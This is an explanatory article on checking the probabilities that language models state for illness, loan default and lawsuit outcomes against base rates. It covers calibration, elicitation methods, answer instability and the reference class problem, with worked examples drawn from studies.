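# Checking AI-stated probabilities against base rates in medicine, finance and law

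## What does it mean to check a probability against a base rate?

A base-rate check compares the probabilities that an AI model gives for a kind of event with how often such events happen. Statisticians have long run these comparisons on weather forecasts and on the risk formulas that doctors use. Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now give such probabilities for an illness, a loan default or a lawsuit. In a June poll, KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

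*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) describes a user who is persistently tired and wonders whether she has diabetes. She is 45, does not smoke and has a body mass index (a measure of weight relative to height) of 29. She asks a model for the baseline probability that she has the disease, and the model returns a percentage.

Say the answer is 19%, and a blood test then shows that she does have diabetes. That result is consistent with both 19% and, say, 11%, because some women with her description would have the disease in either case. It favours 19% over 11% by a factor of 19/11, or about 1.7, which is weak evidence. A negative result would have favoured 11% by a factor of only 1.1. A single result can refute an answer of 0% or 100%, but very few answers in between.

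*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) describes the probabilities of outcomes that happen only once as "fundamentally unknowable", though still open to challenge with data. Because a single event either happens or does not, Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, explains the difference between predictions of 0.6 and 0.9 by counting many events. One would expect roughly 60 of 100 events predicted at 0.6 to occur, and roughly 90 of 100 predicted at 0.9. A model that gives a percentage to each of a thousand women can therefore be tested against their combined outcomes, though not against any one woman's.

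### The terms

The 19% is a *stated probability*, the number a model gives for the chance of an outcome in a particular case. A *base rate* is the share of a defined group in which the outcome occurs, over a stated period where time matters. *Geographic and Sociodemographic Patterns in Prevalence of Diagnosed Diabetes, US, 2021–2024* (Yell, Asiedu-Danso and colleagues, 2026) reports that 10.0% of US adults aged 45 to 54 have a diabetes diagnosis. An auditor who applies that figure to the woman is using her age band as the *reference class*, the group whose base rate is applied to the case. She also belongs to the class of adult women, where the rate is 9.3%, and to many narrower classes, so someone has to choose which class to use.

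The *yardstick* is the data source that supplies the base rate. Yell and colleagues used the National Health Interview Survey, which asks people whether a health professional has ever told them that they have diabetes. Other yardsticks measure something slightly different. *Prevalence of Total, Diagnosed, and Undiagnosed Diabetes in Adults* (Gwira, Fryar and Gu, 2024) uses a survey that also tests blood. It reports that 12.1% of adults aged 40 to 59 have diagnosed diabetes, and that 17.7% have diabetes when cases found only by the blood test are included. A model whose estimates averaged 17% for this age group would look much too high against the first figure and about right against the second, so the auditor has to decide what "has diabetes" means before choosing a yardstick.

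*Odds* express a probability as the chance that an outcome occurs divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 19% is slightly lower than 1 to 4. Odds are useful because evidence about a particular case multiplies them.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a model gives each of 200 lawsuits a 30% chance of failing and about 60 of them fail, the model is calibrated at 30%. *Discrimination* here means the ability to rank cases correctly, not unfair treatment. If a model gave an 8% chance of default to a borrower who defaulted and a 3% chance to one who repaid, it ranked them correctly, even if both probabilities were inaccurate.

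A model can rank people well by risk and still misstate how large their risks are. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes two formulas for the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease that other researchers had tested on two million British patients. Statisticians usually measure discrimination by the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the event was given a higher risk than a randomly chosen person who does not. The formulas had nearly identical AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2-2011 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but NICE Framingham overstated risk. If treatment started at a risk of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

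### Why the averages must match

The method works because correct probabilities for everyone in a group average to the group's base rate. Suppose 110 of 1,000 people have diabetes, a base rate of 11%. Their descriptions sort them into 200 people at higher risk, of whom 35% have the disease, and 800 at lower risk, of whom 5% do. If nothing else is known about a person, the correct probability is 35% for someone at higher risk and 5% for someone at lower risk. These probabilities add up to 200 × 0.35 = 70 for the higher-risk people and 800 × 0.05 = 40 for the lower-risk people. The total is 110, the number of cases, so the average is 11%.

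The same holds for any way of describing people. Write n(x) for the number of people with description x, p(x) for the share of them who have the outcome, and N for the size of the whole group. Then n(x) × p(x) counts the cases with that description, and summing over all descriptions counts every case once:

Σ n(x) · p(x) / N = number of cases / N = base rate

The correct probabilities for everyone in a group average out to the group's base rate. Describing people in more detail spreads the individual probabilities further apart without changing their average. An auditor therefore doesn't need a view on the right probability for any one person. In a representative sample, meaning one whose mix of people matches the group's, the correct probabilities must average out to the base rate, apart from chance variation.

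Suppose a model states a probability of diagnosed diabetes for each person in a representative sample of 1,000 US adults, and the average is 19%. These probabilities imply 190 cases. If the base rate is 11%, close to the 11.3% reported by Gwira and colleagues for US adults, we should expect about 110. Chance typically moves the count in a random sample of this size by only ten or so either way, so it cannot explain the other 80. The stated probabilities are too high by 8 percentage points on average, but we can't tell from the average which ones are too high.

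In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) uses "overall calibration" to mean that the average forecast matches the overall share of events that occur. Dawid's reason for holding forecasters to this standard does not depend on any "true" probabilities. Anyone who sincerely holds a long run of probabilities must, by those same probabilities, expect their average to match the share of events that occur. If it does not, something the forecaster regarded as certain has failed to happen. Dawid rightly treats the criterion as a minimal "sanity check".

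### Who is in the sample, and what a constant can get away with

The identity fails if the sample does not represent the group. In data from Yell and colleagues, 9.8% of all adults had a diabetes diagnosis, but the rate was 1.4% among those in excellent health and 27.4% among those in fair or poor health. An average stated probability of 19% is far too high for a random sample of all adults, but the same average from the same model is too low for a sample of adults in fair or poor health.

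This rules out the most convenient source of cases, the questions that people happen to send. A March poll by KFF (2026) found that younger adults were more likely than older ones to rely on AI for health information. Diabetes is rare among the young, at 1.0% for ages 18 to 24 against 20.2% for ages 65 and over, so their questions lower the share of cases with diabetes. People who ask about diabetes because they feel ill raise it. An auditor can avoid the problem by drawing cases from a representative survey and weighting each respondent by the number of people they represent. Naming the population in the question also helps. In *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024) told each model that the person described was a respondent in a 2018 survey of US residents, reasoning that the same scores generally cannot be calibrated to different populations at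 once.

The other weakness, which remains even with a perfect sample, is that the check tests only the average. If 110 of 1,000 people have diabetes, a model that gives everyone 11% passes, and so does a model that gives 100% to the 110 with diabetes and 0% to the other 890. Dawid gives the example of a forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain every evening in a place where it rains on half of all days. The forecaster satisfies overall calibration even if wet and dry days strictly alternate, so that today's weather is enough to predict tomorrow's.

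A forecast that always states the base rate passes even a test of calibration at every level of stated probability. It uses only one level and is right there, so it is calibrated "by definition", as Cruz and colleagues put it. But it can't be used to tell cases apart. In Höltgen's example, a person minds being caught in the rain three times as much as carrying an umbrella for nothing, and so should take one whenever the chance of rain exceeds 25%. A constant base-rate forecast would lead that person to the same choice every day.

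Giving the same probability for everybody can also get a respectable score. Plečko and colleagues scored models on a scale where 100 means the answers are statistically indistinguishable from survey data and 0 means they are no better than a crude guess, such as 50% for everybody. On this scale, stating the overall rate for everybody scored 46.

Published rates for smaller groups quickly expose a model that gives everyone the same probability. A figure of 11 per cent for everyone is ten times too high for Americans under 25 and about half the diagnosed rate for those over 65. But a single stated probability that differs from the base rate is not a sign of error, since the model may have information about the case that raises or lowers the probability.

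### Published rates and followed-up outcomes

In the diabetes example, the auditor needed only the descriptions of the 1,000 people, the model's numbers and a rate that someone else had already measured, without having to learn which people had the disease. This is a *published-rate check*. It takes little time or money, and it works for outcomes years ahead, provided the old rate still holds. Plečko and colleagues ran such checks at scale. They took ten large US data sources on subjects from health to household finances, asked models about people of various descriptions, and compared the answers with the shares recorded in the data for such people.

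An *outcome check* instead follows the audited cases and records what happened to each. In *DIASENTINEL*, Shueh, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this with an open-weight language model that they had trained further on patient records to predict who would develop type 2 diabetes within a year. They computed the risk from the probabilities the model assigned to its next piece of text, not from a percentage it wrote out. Among 4,982 patients held back from training, the average predicted risk was 21.3%, equivalent to about 1,060 cases, but only 6.0%, or about 300 patients, developed the disease.

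The model ranked patients reasonably well, with an AUC of 0.737, but overstated their average risk more than threefold. Comparing its average prediction with a published rate might have revealed the overstatement, if a suitable rate existed for similar patients. Calculating the AUC requires knowing which patients fell ill, so a published rate would not have been enough. The researchers then rescaled the predictions with a formula that lowered the average to 6.0% and kept the patients in the same order, so the AUC did not change.

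An outcome check on a few hundred random cases will usually expose an average error of 20 points in a model's probabilities, but it can miss much smaller errors. Höltgen gives a bound for random samples. If the probabilities are off by 20 points on average over a whole population, at most about one in ten samples of 200 cases would show an error below 5 points, and at most 0.4% of samples of 500 would.

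Even complete follow-up doesn't reveal individual probabilities, because each case has only one outcome. For a real borrower, there is no known exact chance of default to check a model's answer against. *ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by simulating companies, among other things, with rules that fix the exact chance of default given what a short memo discloses. For one healthcare business in a contracting economy, with strong cash flow and limited access to refinancing, the chance is 12.3%, and a model's answer can be marked directly against that figure.

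### A different number: confidence in an answer

Much of the research on calibration in language models is about the probability that a model's answer is correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the common definition, which is that among the answers a model gives with confidence p, a fraction p are correct. The woman asked for a different quantity, the probability that she has diabetes, and using the word "calibration" for both can cause confusion.

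Suppose someone asks a model what share of US adults have a diabetes diagnosis, and its answer is "11%, and I am 90% sure". The 11% is an estimate for the population, and the 90% is the stated probability that this estimate is correct. We can test the 90% by checking how often the model's answers are correct when it gives that level of confidence. On questions with one correct answer, an accurate model should be close to certain. Cruz and colleagues point out that predictions about people are different, because individuals with the same description have different outcomes, and even the best possible predictor would often give a probability well short of certainty. A good record on questions with one correct answer therefore does not show that a model can predict outcomes for people well.

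Confusing a model's confidence in its answer with the probability of the event can invalidate an audit. Suppose a model answers "no diabetes" for all 1,000 people, each time with 89% confidence. It is right 890 times, so its confidence is perfectly calibrated. An auditor who mistakes the 89% for the risk of diabetes and compares it with the 11% base rate will wrongly report that the model overstated the risk eightfold. For a yes-or-no question, 89% confidence in "no" converts easily to an 11% probability of "yes", but only if the auditor has recorded which answer the confidence refers to.

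One prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) requests the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the model's confidence in that probability, both from 0 to 1. A reply of 0.11 with confidence 0.9 is coherent, and only the 0.11 belongs in a base-rate check. The prompt also instructs a model that cannot answer to "pick the base rate". A model that followed that instruction in every case and gave the correct rate would pass the averaging check with the same forecast each time.

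## How is a model's probability drawn out in a checkable form?

The woman in the diabetes example asked for a percentage and named a disease. Many people ask vaguer questions, such as "what are my chances?", and the answers can't be checked against a base rate. *Elicitation*, the procedure an auditor uses to obtain a probability from a model, therefore starts with a question that specifies the outcome, the time horizon, the population, and what to assume about events that could change the outcome, such as treatment or a settlement.

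### Rewriting the question

Here is one auditable version of "what are my chances?" for each field:

- Medicine: "A woman in England was diagnosed with stage 2 breast cancer in 2022, aged 62, and is having standard treatment. What is the probability that she dies of any cause within five years of diagnosis?"
- Finance: "A small US company took out a five-year bank loan in January 2024. What is the probability that it falls at least 90 days behind on payments within 24 months? Count early repayment as no default."
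- Law: "An employee filed a discrimination claim in a US federal district court in 2023. What is the probability that the court enters judgment for the employee within three years? Count a settlement as no judgment."

The last sentence of the legal question greatly affects the answer. Suppose that of 100 such claims, 70 settle and the court decides 30, of which the employee wins 10. The chance of winning is 10% for a newly filed claim but 33% for a claim that the court decides. An answer of 33% would be right for decided claims but would look more than three times too high if checked against all filings. Similarly, in medicine, a registry death rate that mixes treated and untreated patients is the wrong comparison for a question that assumes treatment.

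### Written numbers

The simplest method is to ask the model to write a number. In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) described a patient, asked for the probability of a condition, and required a reply of exactly two lines, with a number between 0 and 1 for "No" and another for "Yes". A program can read such a reply, and the labels show which outcome each number refers to.

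The probabilities that models write out tend to be coarse. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, tested six families of open-weight models on medical questions with two possible answers, and found that the models usually rounded to the nearest 10%. Some replies also contradicted themselves by choosing an answer and then giving it a probability below 50%. Rounding distorts the probabilities of rare outcomes most, because a model that uses only multiples of 10% has to state a 3% risk as 0% or 10%. Asking for the number of cases per 1,000 people may help.

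### Token probabilities and repeated answers

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token. An auditor can use these *token probabilities* instead of a number the model writes. The prompt describes the case and offers two options, "A. Yes" and "B. No". The auditor reads the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token and divides the first by their sum. If "A" has 0.18 and "B" has 0.72, the model's probability of "Yes" is 0.18/0.90, or 20%.

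Cruz and colleagues built folktexts, a software package that does this with US Census records. It turns a person's survey answers into a short list of facts, then prompts a model with a question, such as whether that person's income was above or below $50,000.

A token probability describes how likely the model is to give a particular answer, which can differ from the probability of the event. Wagner and Abend (2026) illustrate this in *Express Your Doubts* with a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Someone who wants to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should always answer "heads". A model trained to give the best answer should therefore put nearly all its probability on the word "heads", even if it has learned that the chance is 60%. If the question asks for the probability instead, the best answer is "60%". They conclude that, unless someone trains a separate estimator,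 the sound method is to have the model write out the probability, but they don't claim that current models do this well.

The same objection applies to asking a yes-or-no question many times and counting the answers. Each run draws an answer according to the token probabilities, so the share of "yes" answers only approximates those probabilities. If a model has no information to distinguish the 1,000 adults in the diabetes example, its best answer for each is "no", so the share of "yes" answers would be 0% even though 11% of the adults have the disease. Averaging written numbers over repeated runs avoids this problem.

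Most experiments comparing these methods used models that are now old. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, gave two models the records of 660 hospital patients and tried to obtain pre-test probabilities, meaning the chance of a disease before the test results arrive. Sepsis was present in 43% of the patients, an irregular heartbeat in 16% and heart failure in 11%, but the token method always gave between 32.3% and 33.7%. Neither this method nor asking for a written percentage ranked patients better than chance.

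Cruz and colleagues tested 17 models in 2024. Those trained to follow instructions gave token probabilities that were too extreme. The probabilities these models wrote out as numbers were much better calibrated, but slightly worse at ranking people.

Some studies support using token probabilities, but they measured confidence in an answer, not the probability of an event. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2025) tested nine models on medical licensing questions. GPT-4o's token probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.87, compared with about 0.7 for its stated confidence.

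Token probabilities can also be hard to use in practice. Gu and colleagues point out that some commercial providers do not release them, and that a model that reasons in writing before it answers does not put the answer in a fixed place. A written number is therefore the better default for a base-rate check. Token probabilities may still be useful when someone has outcome data to rescale them, as the DIASENTINEL researchers did for diabetes.

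### Probability words

Chatbots often answer in words such as "unlikely", which an auditor must convert into numbers. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to rate 11 such expressions from 0 to 100 and compared the ratings with averages from 20 older studies of people. The models put the words in the same order as people did, but most of their numbers were higher. The largest gap was for "possible", which models rated at about 51 and people at about 37. Most models also rated "unlikely" and "improbable" higher than people did. A patient who hears that side effects are "unlikely" may therefore imagine a lower probability than the one the model assigns to the word.

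The researchers also tested whether each model used probability words consistently. They gave it a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked in a separate query what number the word meant. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama 3 8B, a small older model. Always answering 50 would give an expected error of 25, and four models did worse.

Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, tested how well models turn numbers into words. Nine models saw simulated forecasts and chose among seven phrases, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain". GPT-5.4's choices were on average 8 points from the midpoints of the ranges that experts assign to the phrases. Most of the other models, nearly all of them small, were off by 24 to 41 points. All nine tended to choose phrases that were too strong, although GPT-5.4 overstated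 by only 1 point on average.

These two biases work in opposite directions. If a model attaches too high a number to "unlikely", readers will underestimate the risk it means, but if it picks too strong a phrase for a given number, they will overestimate it. No standard correction can undo both, so an auditor should ask for a number wherever the system can give one. If the system answers only in words, the audit should report the scale used to convert them to numbers.

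### How far the number moves

The same model can give different numbers for the same case. Yamin and colleagues asked four models for each probability five times, and the answers had a standard deviation of nearly 10 percentage points on average. They also tried a second prompt that told the model its estimate would be scored by squared error. That should not change an honest estimate, but the answers from Llama 4 Scout, the weakest model in the test, typically moved by 22 points. Those from GPT-5 with high reasoning effort moved by 7 points, no more than they varied between runs of one prompt.

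Repeating a single prompt can therefore make a model's answers look more stable than they are. On questions about diabetes, Llama's answers varied by only 4 points between runs but shifted by 25 when the prompt included the sentences about scoring.

Irrelevant details can also change a model's score. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, invented 50 psychiatric patients and asked four models to score each patient's risk of hospitalisation. They started with 15 relevant facts per patient and added up to 50 irrelevant ones, such as eye colour and favourite cuisine, five at a time. They ran each combination five times with each of four prompt wordings, for 44,000 runs in total. As irrelevant details were added, GPT-4o mini's scores moved further from the original scores under all four wordings, Llama 3.3's under three, Claude Sonnet 4.6's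 under two and Gemini 2.5 Flash's under one. Scores were generally least stable when the models were told to use formal causal logic and most stable when they were told to use a clinician's judgment.

The largest jump came with the first five details, but ordinary variation between runs would produce a jump there even if the details had no effect, because Panda and colleagues measured the absolute distance from the original score, which starts at zero. Such variation would not explain the continued drift. Some of the "irrelevant" details, such as exercise and relationship status, might also matter to a psychiatrist. Because every prompt told the model to exclude baseline risk, nobody can check these scores against an actual hospitalisation rate.

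Auditors usually query a model through its API, the interface for software, while the public uses a chatbot, and the choice of route can also affect the answers. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, put 50 patients' questions to GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 three times by each route and listed the diagnoses, tests and other medical concepts that each answer added. Two GPT-5.4 answers shared 62% of their combined concepts when they came from the same route and 59% when they came from different routes, so most of the variation between routes also appeared when a question was simply repeated. The web pages cited in the answers varied far more, with an overlap of 17–18% within a route and 11% between routes. Pu and colleagues did not ask for probabilities, so their figures can't be converted into percentage points of risk. But an auditor making claims about a chatbot should test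 at least some cases in the chatbot itself.

An auditor should therefore fix the prompt before seeing any results, repeat each query and report the spread of the answers. The record should include the model version, the date, the access route and any tools the model could use, such as web search.

Repeating a question helps most with individual cases. If single answers have a standard deviation of 10 points, averaging five answers reduces it to about 4.5 (10/√5). For an average over 1,000 people, asking just once about each person already reduces this noise to about 0.3 points. But if a wording raises every answer by 8 points, the average will be 8 points too high however often the auditor repeats the question. To address this, the auditor can choose several reasonable wordings in advance and report the average for each.

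### Does the number contain everything the model's decisions reveal?

A stable probability could still leave out information that affects the model's decisions. Suppose a model gives each of a hundred patients a 30% chance of being ill but, when asked for a diagnosis, says only some of them are ill. If those patients turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its diagnoses reflect information that the 30% left out.

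Yamin and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft Research, tested for this in four medical settings. They used hospital records for questions about structural heart disease and a US telephone survey for questions about diabetes or prediabetes. For the other two settings, fever and colic in children, they drew cases from probability models that a paediatric expert had built. They took 200 cases in each setting and ran every query five times.

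The researchers first asked the model for the probability of the condition. In a separate conversation, so the first answer couldn't influence the second, they gave it the same description and asked whether it could make a decision and what it would decide if forced to. They used its responses to classify its action as diagnosing the condition, ruling it out, or deferring. They then trained one statistical model to predict the true condition from the stated probability alone, and another to predict it from both the probability and the action. If the stated probability already contained all the information the action gave about the condition, adding the action should not improve the prediction.

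This design does not penalise an AI merely for overstating risk. The statistical model estimates how the AI's stated probabilities relate to outcomes. If events the AI puts at 40% regularly happen 20% of the time, the statistical model can correct for that. The test also requires no assumption about how the AI trades off missed diseases against false alarms.

Adding the action reduced the average squared error of the predictions by 15.2% for Llama 4 Scout, 6.2% for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 4.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning. The margins of error for the GPT-5 minimal-reasoning and DeepSeek-R1 reductions included zero, but a more sensitive statistical test detected leftover information for every model in every setting, even after the researchers recalibrated the probabilities.

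Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models, which is fair on average, but the results varied widely between settings. For heart disease, adding the action cut the error by 9.9% for GPT-5 with high reasoning and by 22.4% for DeepSeek-R1. For diabetes, it made almost no difference to the error for any model except Llama.

Part of the gap may be noise. The test used individual runs, and the stated probability varies by about 10 points between runs, so each one is an imprecise reading. A decision from another conversation is in effect a second reading, and two readings usually predict better than one. Repeating the test with each case's average probability would show how much of the gap remains.

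Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the probabilities were consistent with one another, which requires no outcome data. A model's probability for a patient should equal the average of the probabilities it gives for each possible value of an unknown fact, weighted by the probability it assigns to each value. For example, if it gives 12% for a man and 6% for a woman, and assigns each sex a probability of 50%, it should give 9% when the sex is unknown. The models typically broke this rule by much more than a statistical model trained on the true probabilities did, and none was consistently the best.

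## Which group supplies the right base rate?

The woman in the diabetes example is 45, and a model estimated her chance of having the disease at 19%. That is about double the diagnosed rate for women or for her age band, but if she is in fair or poor health, it is well below the 27.4% rate for adults in similar health. Her state and weight would give further rates, each correct for a group she belongs to.

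A single fact about a person can change the base rate greatly. About one in eight US women develop breast cancer in their lifetime. The actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors put her risk at 87%. Höltgen notes that this figure presumably came from data on women with a particular genetic mutation.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the *reference class problem*. The logician John Venn described it in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866, with the case of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is considering a stay in Madeira. Suppose that living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but benefits nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Smith belongs to both groups, so the two statistics support opposite decisions. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach later named the problem. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued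 that every major interpretation of probability runs into some version of it, not only the one that defines probability as a frequency.

Whether Smith has a single true probability is a separate and harder question. An auditor needs to know only which group's rate to use.

### The narrowest class with reliable data

Reichenbach's answer was to use "the narrowest class for which reliable statistics can be compiled". A rate for 45-year-old women in poor health reflects more facts about the patient than a rate for all adults. Buchholz (2023), in *The Deep Neural Network Approach to the Reference Class Problem*, cites formal arguments that narrower classes give more accurate predictions.

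Narrowing a class quickly shrinks the sample. Suppose a survey covers 30,000 adults, and each trait the auditor adds keeps one in five of the remaining people. One trait leaves 6,000 people, two leave 1,200, three leave 240 and four leave 48. If 5 people in a class of 50 have the outcome, the observed rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval, a standard range for the uncertainty due to chance, runs from about 4% to 21%. Stated probabilities of 5% and 19% would both fall within that interval.

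The narrowest class contains only the person in question. A US court in effect used such a class in the case of Charles Shonubi, a Nigerian citizen caught at New York's JFK airport in December 1991 with 427.7 grams of heroin. Shonubi had made at least seven earlier smuggling trips, and sentencing guidelines required an estimate of the total amount he had smuggled. Buchholz recounts that the court first multiplied the last load by eight, which gives about 3.4 kilograms.

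That sentence was overturned for lack of "specific evidence", and the next estimate used the amounts carried by 117 Nigerian smugglers caught at the same airport over the same period. Critics asked why the court should use that group rather than all smugglers at JFK, Nigerian smugglers at any airport, or even toll collectors on the George Washington Bridge, since Shonubi worked as one. In 1997 an appeals court rejected the figures about other smugglers too, and limited the basis for the sentence to the heroin Shonubi was carrying on his last trip.

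Reichenbach's rule also gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a rodeo with 1,000 attendees, only 10 of whom paid. Nine of the 10 Boy Scouts there paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian Boy Scout there, so there is nobody else like him from whom to estimate a narrower rate. The chance that he failed to pay is 99% if he is classed as an attendee, 33% as a Canadian and 10% as a Boy Scout.

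In this version, though, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine Boy Scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make 11 people if the groups didn't overlap, but only 10 people paid. At least one payer must therefore belong to both groups, and Alfred is the only person who does. An auditor with several overlapping rates should check whether the underlying counts limit the combined rate in the same way.

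The base rates of two overlapping groups usually leave a wide range of possible rates for people who belong to both. In *Feature Selection Methods for Solving the Reference Class Problem*, Franklin (2010) repeats an older example about Jones, a Texan philosopher in a world where 99% of Texans and 1% of philosophers are millionaires. Franklin calls the problem unsolved when there is no data on Texan philosophers, but adds that the choice of group matters little when the two rates are close. When the rates conflict, Reichenbach's advice was to collect data on people who belong to both groups.

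### Choosing a class by relevance

Someone also has to decide which traits should narrow a class. In 1971 the philosopher Wesley Salmon proposed using only traits that are statistically relevant. If A is the starting class and B is the outcome, a further trait C is relevant when

P(B | A and C) ≠ P(B | A)

A trait is relevant if the members of a group who have it experience the outcome at a different rate from the group as a whole. Age is relevant to diabetes, but owning a blue handbag presumably is not, so splitting the group by handbag ownership would shrink the data for no gain. Franklin's ideal class follows the same principle by including everyone who shares all the person's relevant features, provided that there are enough such people.

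A trait's relevance depends on what else one knows. Roth and Tolbert retell an incident at the Cosmos Club in Washington, where a white woman handed her coat check to the historian John Hope Franklin, a Black member, and ordered him to bring her coat. Most of the attendants but few of the members were Black, so race alone was some evidence of who worked there. But every attendant wore a uniform, so race would have added no information for anyone who looked for the uniform.

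A trait can help define the group used to check a prediction even if it doesn't cause the outcome. Tobacco stains on the fingers don't cause lung cancer, but people who have them develop it more often because many of them smoke, so a model told about the stains should state a higher probability. Causes matter more when an auditor applies a rate to another place or decade. If smokers switched to cigarettes that left no stain, the old rate for people with stained fingers would no longer apply, but smoking would still cause cancer.

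### Class choice as model selection

Any two groups will differ a little by chance, so a relevance test on real data needs a threshold. In *Law, Statistics, and the Reference Class Problem*, Cheng (2009) proposes taking one from statistical methods for choosing between models.

Cheng gives the example of a plaintiff who developed cancer after a chemical spill. Most US courts let such a case reach a jury if studies show that exposure at least doubled the risk, so each side has a reason to pick a background rate that helps its case. The plaintiff may propose the rate for women under 50 with no family history of cancer, while the defendant points out that she smokes. Suppose her risk after the spill was 2%. If the background rate was 0.8%, the spill multiplied her risk by 2.5, but if it was 1.5%, the spill raised her risk by only a third.

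Cheng compares an overly narrow class to an overly complicated curve through a scatter of points. Both follow the random noise in the data, and so predict new cases badly. Statisticians have formulas that weigh a model's fit against its complexity, and Cheng recommends using one of them to compare classes. The best known is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2p − 2 ln L

Here p is the number of quantities that the analyst estimates from the data, and L is the probability of the observed data under the fitted model. A lower AIC is better.

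In a hypothetical set of 1,000 small-business loans, 40 defaulted, a rate of 4%. Fifty of the loans went to new restaurants, and 5 of those defaulted, a rate of 10%. Comparing the AIC with and without separate rates can help decide whether new restaurants should form their own class. Separate rates for new restaurants and for everyone else lower the −2 ln L term by 3.6, but estimating one extra rate adds 2. The AIC is therefore 1.6 lower with separate classes, so a new restaurant gets a base rate of 10%.

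This result is fragile. If one of the five defaults had come from a different kind of business, the improvement in fit would have been only 1.7, less than the penalty of 2, and restaurants would have returned to the general class at 4%. The Bayesian information criterion, another standard formula, has a larger penalty for the extra rate, ln(1,000) or 6.9, and places restaurants in the general class even with the original five defaults.

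Cheng describes the method as "relatively objective", but for small classes the rate can more than double because of one loan or the analyst's choice of formula. Franklin considers the approach workable and notes that the statistical literature has equally credible alternatives. Cheng does not claim a general solution. The formula can only compare classes that someone has proposed. That is enough in court, where each side proposes one, but an auditor working alone has to propose the candidates.

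Buchholz also objects that when many traits matter and cases are scarce, Cheng's and Franklin's methods avoid overfitting only by leaving out some relevant traits. Buchholz argues that deep neural networks, the technology behind language models, can sometimes use very many traits and still predict new cases well. That may solve the problem for someone who wants a prediction. But an auditor who used a network's output as the base rate would be comparing one model's prediction with another's, and would still need recorded outcomes to find out which was wrong.

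### Blending a narrow class with a broad one

Actuaries often avoid choosing between the 4% and the 10% by taking a weighted average of the two. Statisticians call this *partial pooling*, and actuaries get the weight from *credibility theory*. The Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 25* defines credibility as a measure of the predictive value that an actuary attaches to a particular set of data. In the most common formula, the weight on the narrow class is

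Z = n / (n + k)

where n is the number of cases in the narrow class and k is a constant. The broad class gets the remaining weight, 1 − Z.

With 50 restaurant loans and k = 200, Z is 50/250, or 0.2. The blended rate is 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 4% = 5.2%. Adding 200 imaginary loans that default at the general rate of 4% gives the same figure, because their 8 defaults and the 5 real ones make 13 in 250 loans. As real data accumulate, the imaginary loans matter less. With 800 restaurant loans and the same 10% rate, Z would be 0.8 and the blended rate 8.8%.

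The constant k is the chance variance of individual outcomes within a class, divided by the variance of the true rates across classes. The textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* calls the first the expected value of the process variance and the second the variance of the hypothetical means.

For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance within a class is p(1 − p), or about 0.038 at a rate of 4%. If k is 200, the variance between classes is about 0.038/200, or 0.00019, which gives a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. So k = 200 suits a lender whose types of business mostly have default rates within a few points of 4%. For that lender, bad luck probably explains much of a 10% default rate in only 50 loans. If the true rates had a standard deviation of 4 points instead, k would be 23, Z would be 0.68, and the blended rate would be 8.1%.

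An actuary estimates both variances from the records of many classes. The observed rates of small classes differ partly by chance, so the actuary subtracts the spread that chance alone would produce. Another textbook chapter, *Credibility theory*, traces this approach to work by Bühlmann in the 1960s. An older method gave a class full weight once it had enough cases, and partial weight if it had fewer.

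Blending avoids the sudden jump between 4% and 10%, but someone still has to choose the broad class. If new firms of all kinds default at 8%, an auditor could reasonably blend the restaurants' rate with that one, and the same Z would give 8.4% instead of 5.2%. Blending is also appropriate only if nobody has a specific reason to think the narrow class is unusual. If all 50 restaurants were on a street the city was about to close for a year, pulling their rate towards 4% would be a mistake.

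### Is any class the right one?

Hájek doubted that anyone would find a satisfactory theory of the "right" class. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that people who check calibration within groups also face this problem. Writers on algorithmic fairness often say that a risk score calibrated within each racial group "means the same thing" for members of every group.

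Hu imagines a tool whose score of 8 corresponds to an 80% risk. Among people who score 8, 80% have the outcome in each racial group and in each age group, but the rate is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily, a 20-year-old white woman, scores 8. The rate for her group is 80% if we class her by race or by age, 67.5% by sex, and 70% by all three.

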